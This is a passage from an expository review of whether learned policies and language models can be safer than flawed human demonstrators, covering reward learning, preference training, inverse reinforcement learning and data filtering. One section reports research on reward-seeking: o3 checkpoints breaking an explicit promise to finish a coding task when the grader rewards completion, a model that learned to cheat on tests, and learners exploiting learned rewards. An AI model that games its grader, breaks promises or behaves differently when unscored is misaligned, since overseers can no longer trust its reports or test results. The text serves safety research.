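The D-REX paper also contains a theorem about when a learner will surpass its demonstrators. It assumes that the learned reward is a weighted sum of features of each state, such as speed or distance from the kerb, and that the sizes of the weights add up to no more than 1. The features can be complicated, for example the internal signals of a neural network. The learner is certain to do better than its demonstrators if

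J(best) − J(demonstrations) > f + 2e / (1 − γ).

- J is the average total of the true reward over a run, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. J(best) is the highest possible value, so the left side is how far the demonstrators fall short of it.
- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1. The sum of all the powers of γ is 1/(1 − γ), which acts as the effective length of a run.
- e is the largest error in the learned reward, over all states.
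- f measures how differently the learner and the best policy behave. It adds up each feature over a run for both of them and takes the largest difference.

The proof splits the learner's shortfall into two parts. The part that the learned reward captures is at most f, because the weights are limited. The rest comes from errors in the reward. At each step, these errors can make the best policy look worse than it is by up to e and the learner look better than it is by up to e. Over an effective 1/(1 − γ) steps, they add up to at most 2e/(1 − γ). If the demonstrators' shortfall is larger than the sum of these two bounds, the learner must perform better than they do.

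With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the error term is 2 × 0.01 / 0.01 = 2. Even if the learner matches the best policy in every measured respect, so that f = 0, the guarantee applies only if the demonstrators fall more than 2 units of reward short of that policy. If each step is worth between 0 and 1 and the best policy earns the maximum of 100, the guarantee applies to demonstrators who average 95. For demonstrators who average 99, e would have to be below 0.005.

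So the guarantee is hardest to obtain when the demonstrators are already good, which is a problem for safety. Suppose the true reward is minus the cost, and operators have one accident with a cost of 1 in every 1,000 trips. Their average shortfall is at most 0.001, so e would have to be below 0.000005 in every state, including states nobody has visited.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and it is rather loose, so a learner can be safer than careful demonstrators without meeting it. For example, if two routes are equally good and the learner takes the other one, f can be large even though the learner does no worse. Nobody can check the condition in practice, because that would require knowing the true reward. It also concerns the average demonstration, so meeting it doesn't guarantee that the learner improves on the best one.

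More comparisons should make e smaller. Under simplifying assumptions, Brown and colleagues show that each random comparison rules out about half of the remaining wrong rewards, so seven comparisons rule out 99%. But comparisons between real recordings aren't random, and many quite different rewards can fit the same ranking. Comparisons also can't show how bad an accident is if none of the recordings includes one.

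### Learning what to avoid

*OSIL* (2026) learns a cost from comparisons and otherwise copies the demonstrators, so its policy has less freedom than T-REX's to move away from the data. It starts with a large pool of recordings that earned high rewards at widely varying cost, plus 50 recordings marked as undesirable because they earned high rewards at high cost. No individual step is labelled.

A network assigns each step a cost between 0 and 1, and the pairwise loss pushes the total for a marked recording above the total for one from the pool. Some of these comparisons are wrong because the pool also contains dangerous recordings, but the marked ones are worse on average. For a simulated walking robot with a speed limit, the marked recordings had a mean cost of 616, compared with 125 for the pool. Another loss gives steps that occur close together similar internal representations, which lowered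 the final cost on most tasks. The policy then learns to predict the recorded actions while keeping its predicted future cost low.

Across six simulated tasks, OSIL did nearly 2.8 times better on cost than the best rival method. It was about as safe as a Constrained Decision Transformer that had access to the true rewards and costs. The learned cost closely tracked the true cost on three tasks and partly tracked it on the other three.

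This is good evidence that a few dozen bad examples can replace cost labels. It is weaker evidence that a learner can surpass its safest demonstrator, because the pool included low-cost runs for the learner to copy. On one navigation task, safety got steadily worse as the number of marked examples fell from 50 to 5 and as more of them were mislabelled. When the marked set also included runs that were bad only because they earned little reward, neither OSIL nor the methods it was compared with learned to be safe, apparently because too few examples of real danger remained. The paper warns that the learner may not avoid a harm that is missing from the examples, and that it picks up the biases of the people who choose them.

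### How preference training changes a language model

Developers of language models often begin by training a model to copy written answers. The model then produces several answers to each question, and people or other models pick the better of two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns from these choices with the pairwise loss, and the language model practises against it. To stop the model from drifting too far, training maximises

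E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where r is the learned reward for answer y to question x, π is the model in training and π₀ is the copier it started as. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π's answers have moved from π₀'s, and β sets how much that counts. The best policy for this objective has a simple form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Suppose that 99% of the answers written for a question are dangerous, but raters who compare a safe answer with a dangerous one choose the safe one 88% of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward difference of 2. With β = 1, the odds of a safe answer rise by a factor of about 7, and the share of safe answers rises from 1% to 7%. With β = 0.25, the odds rise by a factor of about 3,000, and the share rises to 97%. A model trained to imitate the same answers and sampled at low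 temperature would give a dangerous answer every time.

Preference training can therefore produce answers much safer than the written examples, provided that the copier gives a safe answer at least occasionally and raters recognise it as better. If π₀(y | x) is zero, it stays zero whatever the reward.

### What the comparisons must cover

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular method that trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or practice, but it needs much better data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the concept of coverage to explain why. An example with three answers shows the problem.

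Suppose raters have compared only answers A and B, and DPO's loss is lowest when A is four times as likely as B. A model that gives A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time achieves this. So does a model that gives A 40% of the time, B 10% of the time, and C, a recipe for poison that no rater has seen, the other 50%. Both models have the same loss because it depends only on the ratio between A and B.

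Song and colleagues prove that DPO can fail without limit on the objective above unless the copier π₀ covers every answer that any policy might give. The unlimited loss comes from the drift penalty, since KL is infinite when a model gives answers that π₀ never would. RLHF does better because it calculates that penalty on answers that the model generates during training, so a drift towards C shows up. If the learned reward stays between −R′ and R′, the drift can't exceed 2R′/β, and π₀ only has to cover policies within that distance. The remaining shortfall is proportional to

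C√ε,

where C is the highest concentrability coefficient among those policies, with π₀'s answers as the data, and ε is the reward model's average squared error.

A smaller β allows a bigger improvement over the written answers, as in the example above, but it also allows more drift, which requires data with broader coverage. In offline reinforcement learning, pessimism made it enough for the data to cover one good policy. Song and colleagues suspect that ordinary RLHF needs broader coverage than that, and that the pessimistic version is impractical for language models.

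They also tested whether preference training can find an answer better than any that raters compared. In a simulation with 100 possible answers, each described by 16 features, they generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 answers that did not include the best one. Both RLHF and DPO raised the probability of the best answer while lowering that of the preferred answers in the data. When the answers had no features in common, DPO still moved probability towards answers outside the data, on average, but regardless of whether they were good. Raising the probability of the best answer is the same kind of extrapolation as leaving a pedestrian a wider gap than anyone demonstrated, which depends on features that connect the new gap with the old ones.

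These results are about preferred answers, which are not necessarily safer. Song and colleagues measured the quality of summaries and chat in their experiments on real language models, and they note that their method may not address toxic behaviour.

### Why fresh answers help

A model trained on mostly unsafe written examples seldom produces a safe answer to compare. If it does so 1% of the time, only about 20 of 1,000 pairs of its answers will include a safe one. Suppose training on those pairs raises the share of safe answers to 20%. Because the improved model generates the next 1,000 pairs, about 360 of them will include a safe answer.

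Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* for a version of DPO that generates new answers in each round, collects comparisons and updates the model. Let r be the distance between the model's parameters and the target's. In their setting, the coverage coefficient is at most e²ʳ, so shrinking r from 3 to 1 lowers this limit from about 403 to about 7. Each round then starts with better coverage than the last, as long as the batches are large enough for the first update to move the model towards the target.

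C now stands for the coverage coefficient at the start. A learner limited to comparisons from the original model needs on the order of C/ε² of them to get within ε of the target, whichever method it uses. With fresh answers, it needs about C · ln(1/ε). Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore takes 100 times as much data when the comparisons come from the original model, but only twice as much with fresh answers.

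The target is the policy that the raters' preferences define. Kim and colleagues assume that comparisons follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and that the model class can represent the target. If raters misjudge what is safe, fresh answers lead the learner to the wrong policy sooner. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which repeated training on a single AI model's judgements made the learner worse.

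### Raters who make the same mistake

T-REX works well despite scattered errors in the rankings. When Brown and colleagues randomly swapped neighbouring recordings in a ranking, the method tolerated up to about 15% wrong pairs. They also paid people online to compare clips from the games. The most common of six votes was right on only 63–88% of pairs, depending on the game, yet the learner still beat the demonstrator in five of eight games.

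But preference training can amplify shared errors, just as low temperature does. Suppose half of the written answers to a medical question recommend a dangerous dose, and 60% of raters prefer the dangerous answer because it sounds more confident. The odds that a rater prefers it are 1.5, and training with β = 0.1 raises these odds to the tenth power, which is about 58. The dangerous answer then goes from 50% of the model's output to 98%. A plain copier would have stayed at 50%, so preference training makes the learner less safe than the people whose answers it copied.

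### Harms too rare to compare

If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, 10,000 pairs of answers contain about 20 dangerous ones, probably of several kinds. Collecting fresh answers doesn't solve this, because once training has cut the rate to one in 10,000, the next 10,000 pairs contain about two. Developers can use prompts designed to provoke dangerous answers, but somebody has to think of the right prompts.

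Comparisons between whole trips also don't show where the harm happened. Suppose a one-minute trip ranks low because of a single near miss. A random five-second clip from it includes that moment only about 9% of the time. The other clips still get the label "worse", even though nothing went wrong in them. The network could learn what near misses have in common from thousands of examples, but with only three it may learn to penalise something incidental, such as the weather.

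Adding up rewards also lets good moments offset bad ones. If smooth driving earns a little reward at every step, enough of it outweighs a near miss, even if no rater would have accepted that trade.

### Learners that exploit the reward

A learned reward is least reliable for behaviour that nobody has compared, and a policy trained on it will find behaviour that it scores too highly. In Q*bert, the T-REX learner scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a trick that appears in none of the demonstrations. The learned reward predicted the true score poorly in that game, so the high score was partly luck. In Pong, the learned reward came to favour long games that neither side clearly won. Such surprises are harmless in a video game, but the same search could find an unsafe shortcut that the reward network wrongly scores highly.

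Language models can go further and work out what the scoring process rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader, the process that scores its answers, will reward. To measure this, they trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, with a different set for each copy. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. The difference in the copies' behaviour shows how far the model favours what the grader rewards over what the leadership wants.

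They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during capability training, before any safety training. The model could finish one coding task only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

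The model also sided with the grader more as training went on, on average across 14 coding tests, though not equally in all of them. Højmark and colleagues also compared another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, with a version that had learned to cheat on tests during training. Behaviour shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version that cheated.

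The o3 versions learned mainly from automatic scores, with no raters comparing their answers, so these figures don't measure the effect of preference training. But a reward model is also a grader, so any learner trained against one has the same incentive.

More comparisons may not fix this. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that seeks approval gives the same answers as one that shares the developers' aims, so training has nothing to correct. When the approval-seeking model misbehaves and loses reward, it may learn only that graders penalise that behaviour in that setting. A model that only imitates careful people isn't seeking approval, so it lacks that reason to be less careful when nobody is scoring it.

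Establishing that such a learner is safer than its demonstrators is hard because safety tests are graded too. The late version of o3 might break 9% of its promises in a test that appeared to reward honesty, and 87% for a user whose request looked like a task where only finishing counts.

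## Can the demonstrators' goal be inferred when none of them achieves it?

Someone who watches a beginner miss a basketball hoop ten times can tell what the beginner was aiming at, and may then make the shot. Inverse reinforcement learning similarly infers a reward from the demonstrators' behaviour, then trains a policy to maximise it. If the inferred goal includes avoiding harm, the learner may avoid harm more reliably than the demonstrators did. T-REX and D-REX also learn a reward, but they need a ranking, which the methods below replace with an assumption about the demonstrators or their goals.

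### Many goals explain the same behaviour

The field began with Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which describes the set of rewards that make an observed policy optimal. That set is always large. A constant reward, for example, makes every policy optimal.

Mistakes make the ambiguity worse. Suppose an operator fails to look before crossing a driveway one time in twenty. She may want to avoid collisions but have occasional lapses. She may care only about speed, and look when it doesn't slow her down. She may even want collisions and be bad at causing them. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that any reward fits any behaviour if we know nothing about how the person turns goals into actions. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because reversing both the goal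 and the way she pursues it gives an about equally simple explanation. Watching her in more places won't necessarily show which goal she has either.

The learner needs an assumption about how people fall short of their goal, and it can't get one just by watching them. A common assumption is that people take each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how reliable they are. Serious mistakes are then rarer than minor ones. This describes random slips reasonably well, but not habits. An operator who rolls through every quiet stop line would look to this learner like someone whose goal is to roll through stop lines.

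### Knowing only what is good and what is bad

*A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) assumes much less about the demonstrator and a little more about the goal. The designer lists some measures, such as speed and distance from other cars, and says only that more of each is better. The true reward is a weighted sum of these measures, with unknown weights that are at least 0 and add up to 1.

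Let μ(π) be the list of policy π's average totals on the measures, and μ_E the demonstrator's. The learner looks for the policy that does best against the least favourable weights w:

v* = max over π of min over w of w · (μ(π) − μ_E).

The least favourable weights put all the weight on the measure where the learner gains least, so the learner maximises its smallest gain. The largest value this smallest gain can take is v*. If an operator scores 0.5 for clearance and 0.6 for speed, and some policy scores 0.7 on both, the gains are 0.2 and 0.1, so v* is at least 0.1. v* can't be negative, because copying the demonstrator gives a gain of 0 on every measure. The learner's true reward is at least the demonstrator's plus v*, minus an error term for limited data, limited computation and any mismatch between the measures and the real goal.

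Syed and Schapire tested this in a simple motorway simulator with two deliberately flawed drivers. One always drove at top speed and ignored collisions, while the other drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast driver | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Learner that watched the fast driver | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad driver | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
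| Learner that watched the bad driver | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Learner with no demonstrator | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Both learners were much safer than their demonstrators, but the learner with no demonstrator was safer than the one that watched the fast driver. The method doesn't let a learner do worse than its demonstrator on any measure, so the learner that watched the fast driver had to keep driving at top speed. It couldn't improve on that speed, so v* was 0 and the method didn't guarantee any improvement.

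Most of the safety therefore came from the designers, who specified that collisions are bad. If designers aren't sure whether a measure is good or bad, they can include both the measure and its negative. A gain on one is then a loss on the other, so v* is 0 and the learner can only mimic the demonstrator.

### Stating how far each demonstrator falls short

A different kind of prior knowledge is how good each demonstrator is. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) assigns each demonstrator k a number εₖ, the most by which that demonstrator could fall short of the best possible reward. An earlier paper, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (2024), used similar information but also required demonstrations from an optimal agent.

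With d for a policy's visit frequencies, its average reward under r is r · d, and its shortfall is

S(r, d) = max over d′ of r · d′ − r · d.

The learner keeps every reward r that satisfies S(r, dₖ) ≤ εₖ for all demonstrators, and these rewards form the feasible reward set. Rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 over all states and actions, so the bounds have a fixed scale. Adding a demonstrator can shrink the feasible reward set but never enlarge it.

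For example, operator A waits at the first of the two junctions and rushes through the second, and operator B does the reverse. Suppose, for simplicity, that the right choice at each junction is worth one point and that each operator is at most one point short of the best possible score.

| Possible goal | A's shortfall | B's shortfall | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait at both | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Wait, then rush | 0 | 2 | No |
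| Rush, then wait | 2 | 0 | No |
| Rush at both | 1 | 1 | Yes |

B's bound rules out the goal that would make A perfect, and A's bound rules out the goal that would make B perfect. The goals that survive are waiting at both junctions, which neither operator did, and rushing at both. With three junctions and three operators who each rush a different one, the only goal that survives is waiting at all three. The full method allows choices to matter by any amount, so more goals survive than in this simplified version.

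A completely flat reward also remains possible, however many demonstrators there are. Kim and colleagues therefore choose, from the remaining rewards, the one under which the average demonstrator most outperforms a baseline policy known to be poor. If the baseline rushes at both junctions, the learner correctly chooses waiting. They suggest using a random policy when no natural baseline exists, but that wouldn't help here because a random policy averages one point under either goal, as the operators do.

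### Two guarantees

Let d* be the visit frequencies of the best policy under the true reward. Both theorems limit how far this policy can fall short under any reward the learner keeps.

Theorem 3.6 applies when some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like the best policy. If the mixture has visit frequencies d and average bound ε, then for every kept reward r,

S(r, d*) ≤ ‖d − d*‖₁ + ε,

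where ‖d − d*‖₁ adds up the differences in visit frequency. The mixture falls short by at most ε, and replacing it with the best policy changes the reward by no more than the distance between them. For a single junction where an operator waits 99% of the time and has a bound of 0.01, the limit is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. For the two specialists, every mixture is at a distance of 1 from always waiting. That limit is useless, because no shortfall can exceed 1 anyway.

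Theorem 3.7 is meant for specialists like these, and needs no demonstrator who is close to optimal. It starts from an identity:

S(r, dₖ) = S(r, d*) + r · (d* − dₖ).

The last term is the best policy's lead over demonstrator k under reward r. Suppose r is a wrong reward under which the best policy falls short by more than δ. If the best policy also leads k by more than εₖ − δ, the two terms add up to more than εₖ, so r breaks k's bound and the learner discards it. The theorem requires such a demonstrator for every wrong reward of this kind. It guarantees the lead by comparing r with a reward under which the best policy is optimal and k falls short by nearly its full bound. Under every remaining reward, the best policy is then within δ of optimal. Coverage here means that each such wrong reward is ruled out by some demonstrator's bound. It differs from the concentrability coefficient, which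 measures how often the data show each safe step.

This condition fails for any goal that rewards only things the best policy never does, such as rushing at both junctions, because the best policy then has no lead over anybody. If the best policy falls far short under such a goal, δ must be at least as large as that shortfall. The bounds may still rule the goal out, as they do with three operators, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

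### Where likelihood and ranking go wrong

Proposition 3.9 shows that two standard approaches can have a large error even when the limit in Theorem 3.6 is close to zero. The first is the likelihood method, which chooses the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable. Suppose one operator waits at a junction 99% of the time, with a bound of 0.01, and nine others always rush, with a bound of 1. Waiting makes up only 9.9% of the recordings, so a likelihood method that treats all ten as equally reliable infers that rushing is the goal. Giving more weight to the careful operator doesn't fix this, because enough bad operators can still outweigh the careful one.

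Under the feasible-set method, a reward that favours rushing by g makes the careful operator fall short by 0.99g, so the bound limits g to about 0.01. The other nine operators rule out nothing, and adding thousands more like them wouldn't change that. But anyone who knew that one operator was this good could copy that operator.

In the ranking example, one demonstrator always takes the best action, two nearly always take the second-best and one takes the worst. The first three are each ranked above the fourth but not against one another. A method like T-REX then gives all the reward to the second-best action, because more comparisons favour it. A single comparison between the best demonstrator and either of the two second-best ones would correct this, so the example shows the risk of using an incomplete ranking.

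### What the experiments measured

Kim and colleagues built 20-by-20 grid worlds with 20 portals, some of which are useful shortcuts. In one test, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to the twentieth, which was perfect. In the other test, each demonstrator knew a different single portal. The figures below show the best policy's shortfall under the learned reward, averaged over 20 maps.

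| | Feasible-set method | Likelihood method |
|---|---|---|
| Improving demonstrators: 1 | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Improving demonstrators: 20 | 0.002 | 0.330 |
| One-portal specialists: 1 | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One-portal specialists: 20 | 0.043 | 0.550 |

The specialists are the important case because only one of the 20 knows any given portal, so a majority vote would ignore it. The method also worked with the same bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator, so it didn't need a precise estimate for each.

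In the language-model test, a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained to score answers to arithmetic problems that need up to five calls to calculation tools. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model scored the correct answer above one with a single wrong tool 63.7% of the time with one demonstrator and 75.2% with all five. The likelihood method averaged 32.3%, worse than guessing. But the baseline consisted entirely of "unknown" calls, which gave the learner a strong hint about which mistake to avoid, and unsafe habits in real data are seldom so easy to spot.

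Both experiments tested the learned reward, not a policy trained on it, and neither measured harm. A reward can rank the best policy near the top and still give a dangerous policy the same score.

### When the bounds are wrong

The guarantees assume that the stated bounds don't exclude the true goal. Suppose someone wrongly certifies operator A as perfect. Only the goal "wait, then rush" fits that claim. If B's bound is still one point, B's behaviour rules out that goal, so none remains and the designers learn that something is wrong. If B's bound is two points, the goal isn't ruled out, so the learner concludes that rushing the second junction is part of the goal and copies A's unsafe habit on every trip.

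Bounds that are too loose are less dangerous than bounds that are too tight, but they are less useful because they rule out fewer goals. With two points for each operator, all four goals remain possible. When nobody knows the bounds, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on separate data. This requires another way to measure performance, and if that measure misses a harm, tightening the bounds can rule out the goal of avoiding that harm.

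For safety, incident records are a natural source of bounds. The best possible number of unsafe events is often zero, in which case an operator's incident rate is also their shortfall on safety. This method needs one number per operator instead of a label for every step. But serious incidents are rare, so a short record with no incidents doesn't justify a bound of zero.

Researchers have studied the effects of wrong assumptions mainly in methods that model how people choose actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also found that this can happen when the errors are chosen adversarially, but that under reasonable conditions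 the reward error grows only in proportion to the model error. A habit shared by all the demonstrators could be closer to the adversarial case, because it biases every demonstration in the same direction.

Suppose every operator parks the robot across dropped kerbs, where it blocks wheelchair users. If the bounds were set without counting this harm, they may be too small and exclude the true goal. Bounds that do count it allow the true goal, but they also allow one in which such parking is harmless, and the recordings can't distinguish the two. Choosing the reward that gives the demonstrators the biggest lead over the baseline then tends to favour whatever they all do. Kim and colleagues also describe an optional penalty on rewards that make unrecorded actions look optimal. If nobody ever parked anywhere else, this penalises rewards that make parking clear of the kerbs look optimal, even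 though that is the safe choice.

### Adding a safety requirement and checking it

If the demonstrations don't reveal a harm, the designer can specify it directly. Zhou and Li do this in a grid world where the expert had a 24.6% chance of entering an unsafe cell. The expert's policy is optimal under the true reward, but that reward only discourages entering unsafe cells, and each move has a 20% chance of being random. So even a learner that inferred the goal perfectly could have entered an unsafe cell about a quarter of the time.

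Their method adds a list of unsafe states and a limit on the probability of reaching one. It then repeats a loop:

1. The learner proposes a policy that resembles the expert's.
2. A program called a model checker calculates the policy's probability of reaching an unsafe state, using a mathematical model of the environment.
3. If the probability is above the limit, another program produces a counterexample, which is a set of unsafe trajectories that together exceed the limit.
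4. The learner looks for a reward that favours the expert's behaviour and penalises the counterexamples, and trains a new policy on it.

The resulting policy had a 19.0% chance of entering an unsafe cell when the limit was 20%, and a 4.2% chance when the limit was 5%. These policies are safer than the expert because the designer set a limit, not because the learner inferred a safer goal from the demonstrations. If the method starts from a policy that meets the limit, such as staying in the first cell, it is guaranteed to return one that also meets the limit and resembles the expert at least as closely as the starting policy does.

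Stricter limits can reduce performance. In a second test, the learner had to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 200 steps, and a manoeuvre was unsafe if the pole leaned too far while the cart was too far from the centre. None of the 2,000 demonstrations included an unsafe manoeuvre.

| Policy | Chance of an unsafe manoeuvre | Average steps balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 49.1% | 165 |
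| Limit of 30% | 17.2% | 121 |
| Limit of 10% | 7.2% | 136 |
| Limit of 5% | 0.04% | 83 |
| Safest possible | 0% | 8 |

The safest policy lets the pole fall. The percentages are also only as accurate as the model of the environment, which Zhou and Li had to build from sampled data for this task. For a delivery robot, that model would have to include how pedestrians behave.

### Beating demonstrations on every measure

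A learner can also improve on its demonstrators without identifying their goal. If its trip takes no longer than a recorded one and has no more near misses or kerb strikes, it's at least as good however the operator weighs those three measures. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, turn this comparison into a training objective. Like Syed and Schapire, they need to know which direction is better on each measure, but they compare the learner with each demonstration separately rather than with the average.

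Let fₖ be the total on cost measure k. The learner's subdominance to a demonstration is

Σₖ max(0, αₖ(fₖ(learner) − fₖ(demonstration)) + 1),

where αₖ sets how much each measure counts. This is zero only if the learner is better on every measure by a margin of at least 1/αₖ. Bad demonstrations are easy to beat by that margin, so they soon stop influencing the learner, whereas they would drag down an average. The demonstrations that still matter also give a guarantee. If 40 out of 200 do, the learner should match or beat at least 80% of new demonstrations on every measure, on average over possible training sets.

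Ziebart and colleagues tested this on recordings of 20 people moving a cursor to a target. Their learner matched or beat 78% of unseen demonstrations on every measure, compared with 50% for a likelihood method. Removing the slowest demonstrations from the training data raised the likelihood method's share to 72% at best.

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to reinforcement learning. It assumes that demonstrators satisfice, meaning that each demonstration was good enough by its demonstrator's own standard, which can change with experience or fatigue. A learner that does at least as well as the demonstration on every measure also meets that standard, without knowing what it is. On five simulated control tasks, the main version of the method matched or beat a demonstration on every measure 1.03 to 2.64 times as often as a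 randomly chosen demonstration did. T-REX almost never did. For example, it kept a pole upright nearly perfectly but moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrators had. A learned reward can hide this kind of side effect, and on a street the extra movement might be dangerous.

When trained on human demonstrations of landing a spacecraft, the same version scored 193 on average, compared with 173 for the demonstrators. Shah and colleagues' four other versions scored between −487 and 6, so the method doesn't reliably surpass human demonstrators. These scores measure performance and don't count harm separately.

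The main difficulty for safety is that there may be no trip that matches or beats every demonstration. Suppose one operator finishes in 40 seconds with two near misses and another takes 60 seconds with none. Matching or beating both would require a trip of at most 40 seconds with no near misses, which may be impossible. A 40-second trip with one near miss matches or beats the first operator on both measures, and a 60-second trip with none matches the second. The two trips are equally good if judged by the share of demonstrations they match or beat.

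## Does removing unsafe material from human data make the learner safer?

Developers can change flawed recordings before training instead of inferring a safer goal from them. They usually filter the data, removing or down-weighting whatever someone judges unsafe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes the removal of sexual content and sensitive personal information from the model's training text, and a plan to add detectors for individual harms. Filtering can keep specific dangerous knowledge out of a language model. It is less reliable against bad behaviour, partly because a learner that has never seen examples of a harm may not recognise it.

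### Four ways to treat unsafe data

Every version of this approach relies on a judge, meaning the person or program that sorts the data.

| Operation | What the learner trains on | What the judge has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Remove whole items | Only the trips or documents that pass | Whether an item contains anything unsafe |
| Remove parts | Everything except the unsafe steps or words | Where in the item the harm lies |
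| Reweight | Everything, but some data count more | How much better some data are than others |
| Label | Everything, with the unsafe data marked, so that users can ask for the safe kind | Which data are unsafe, because a missed item teaches the learner that unsafe behaviour is safe |

The choice between removing whole trips and removing only the unsafe steps matters most when every recording is flawed. In the two-junction example, removing every unsafe trip leaves no data at all. Removing only the two rushed crossings leaves operator A's wait at the first junction and operator B's wait at the second. A learner that simply copies those steps waits at both junctions, which makes it safer than either operator.

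Removing unsafe steps works only if the harm lies in the steps that the judge removes. Suppose the operator approaches a junction too fast and has a near miss ten steps later. A judge that removes only the near miss leaves the fast approach in the data and removes any example of how to recover.

### What an imperfect filter leaves behind

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 items are unsafe, and that a filter catches 90% of them but wrongly discards 10% of the safe ones. It leaves 5 unsafe items and 855 safe ones, so about 0.6% of the remaining data is unsafe. In general, if u is the unsafe share at the start, r the share of unsafe items caught and w the share of safe items wrongly discarded, the unsafe share afterwards is

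u(1 − r) / [u(1 − r) + (1 − u)(1 − w)].

Of the 140 items the filter discards, 95 are safe. The ratio of safe to unsafe items discarded gets worse as unsafe items get rarer. If only one item in 1,000 were unsafe, the same filter would discard about 111 safe items for every unsafe one it caught.

Cutting the unsafe share from 5% to 0.6% doesn't necessarily make the learner eight times safer. One reason is that a filter tends to miss the same kind of item repeatedly. Suppose it misses five unsafe items, all on one subject, and only one safe item on that subject remains. An exact copier will then be unsafe on that subject 83% of the time, and a low-temperature copier will be unsafe every time. On subjects where unsafe items are a small minority, low temperature can instead bring the learner's unsafe rate below that of the data.

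A learner can also produce something unsafe that was never in its data. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on sets of about 8 million pictures with different shares of unsafe ones. They gave each version 1,000 harmless prompts and 9,000 prompts meant to provoke unsafe images.

| Unsafe share of training images | Unsafe outputs from harmless prompts | Unsafe outputs from provocative prompts |
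|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

The filter had a clear effect, but the requests mattered more than the data. To check whether missed images explained the unsafe outputs at 0% unsafe training data, Friedrich and colleagues discarded every image that any of four classifiers flagged. The overall unsafe rate fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. They suspect the generator combines harmless elements into unsafe scenes. For example, a generator trained on pictures of knives and pictures of people could produce an image of a stabbing.

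The proportion of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to unsafe outputs 20.6% of the time in a set of 8 million and 26.2% of the time in a set of 1 million. The benefit of filtering was also fragile. When Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned the cleanest model on only safe images, its unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

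Removing unsafe material has worked best for keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model. Language models get most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, when they learn to predict huge amounts of text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters and tried to keep them ignorant of biology that might help someone build a weapon. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8–9% of all documents.

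On a test that scored each possible answer separately, so that the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did about as well as chance. Filtering didn't measurably reduce their general knowledge. To simulate an attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of relevant biology. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

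But a model can use a fact it never learned if the prompt supplies it. The filtered models did well on biothreat questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text, prevented this. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. How well filtering holds up may also depend on the kind of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that an attacker can reverse the filtering with fairly few resources in models trained on protein sequences.

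Removing parts of documents can be more precise than removing whole documents. If an article about growing vegetables indoors mentions salmonella once, a document filter must either keep the mention or discard the whole article. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared document filtering with token filtering by trying to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping biology. In the largest models, document filtering reduced performance on medical text to that of an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Token filtering reduced it to that of an unfiltered model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the computing power.

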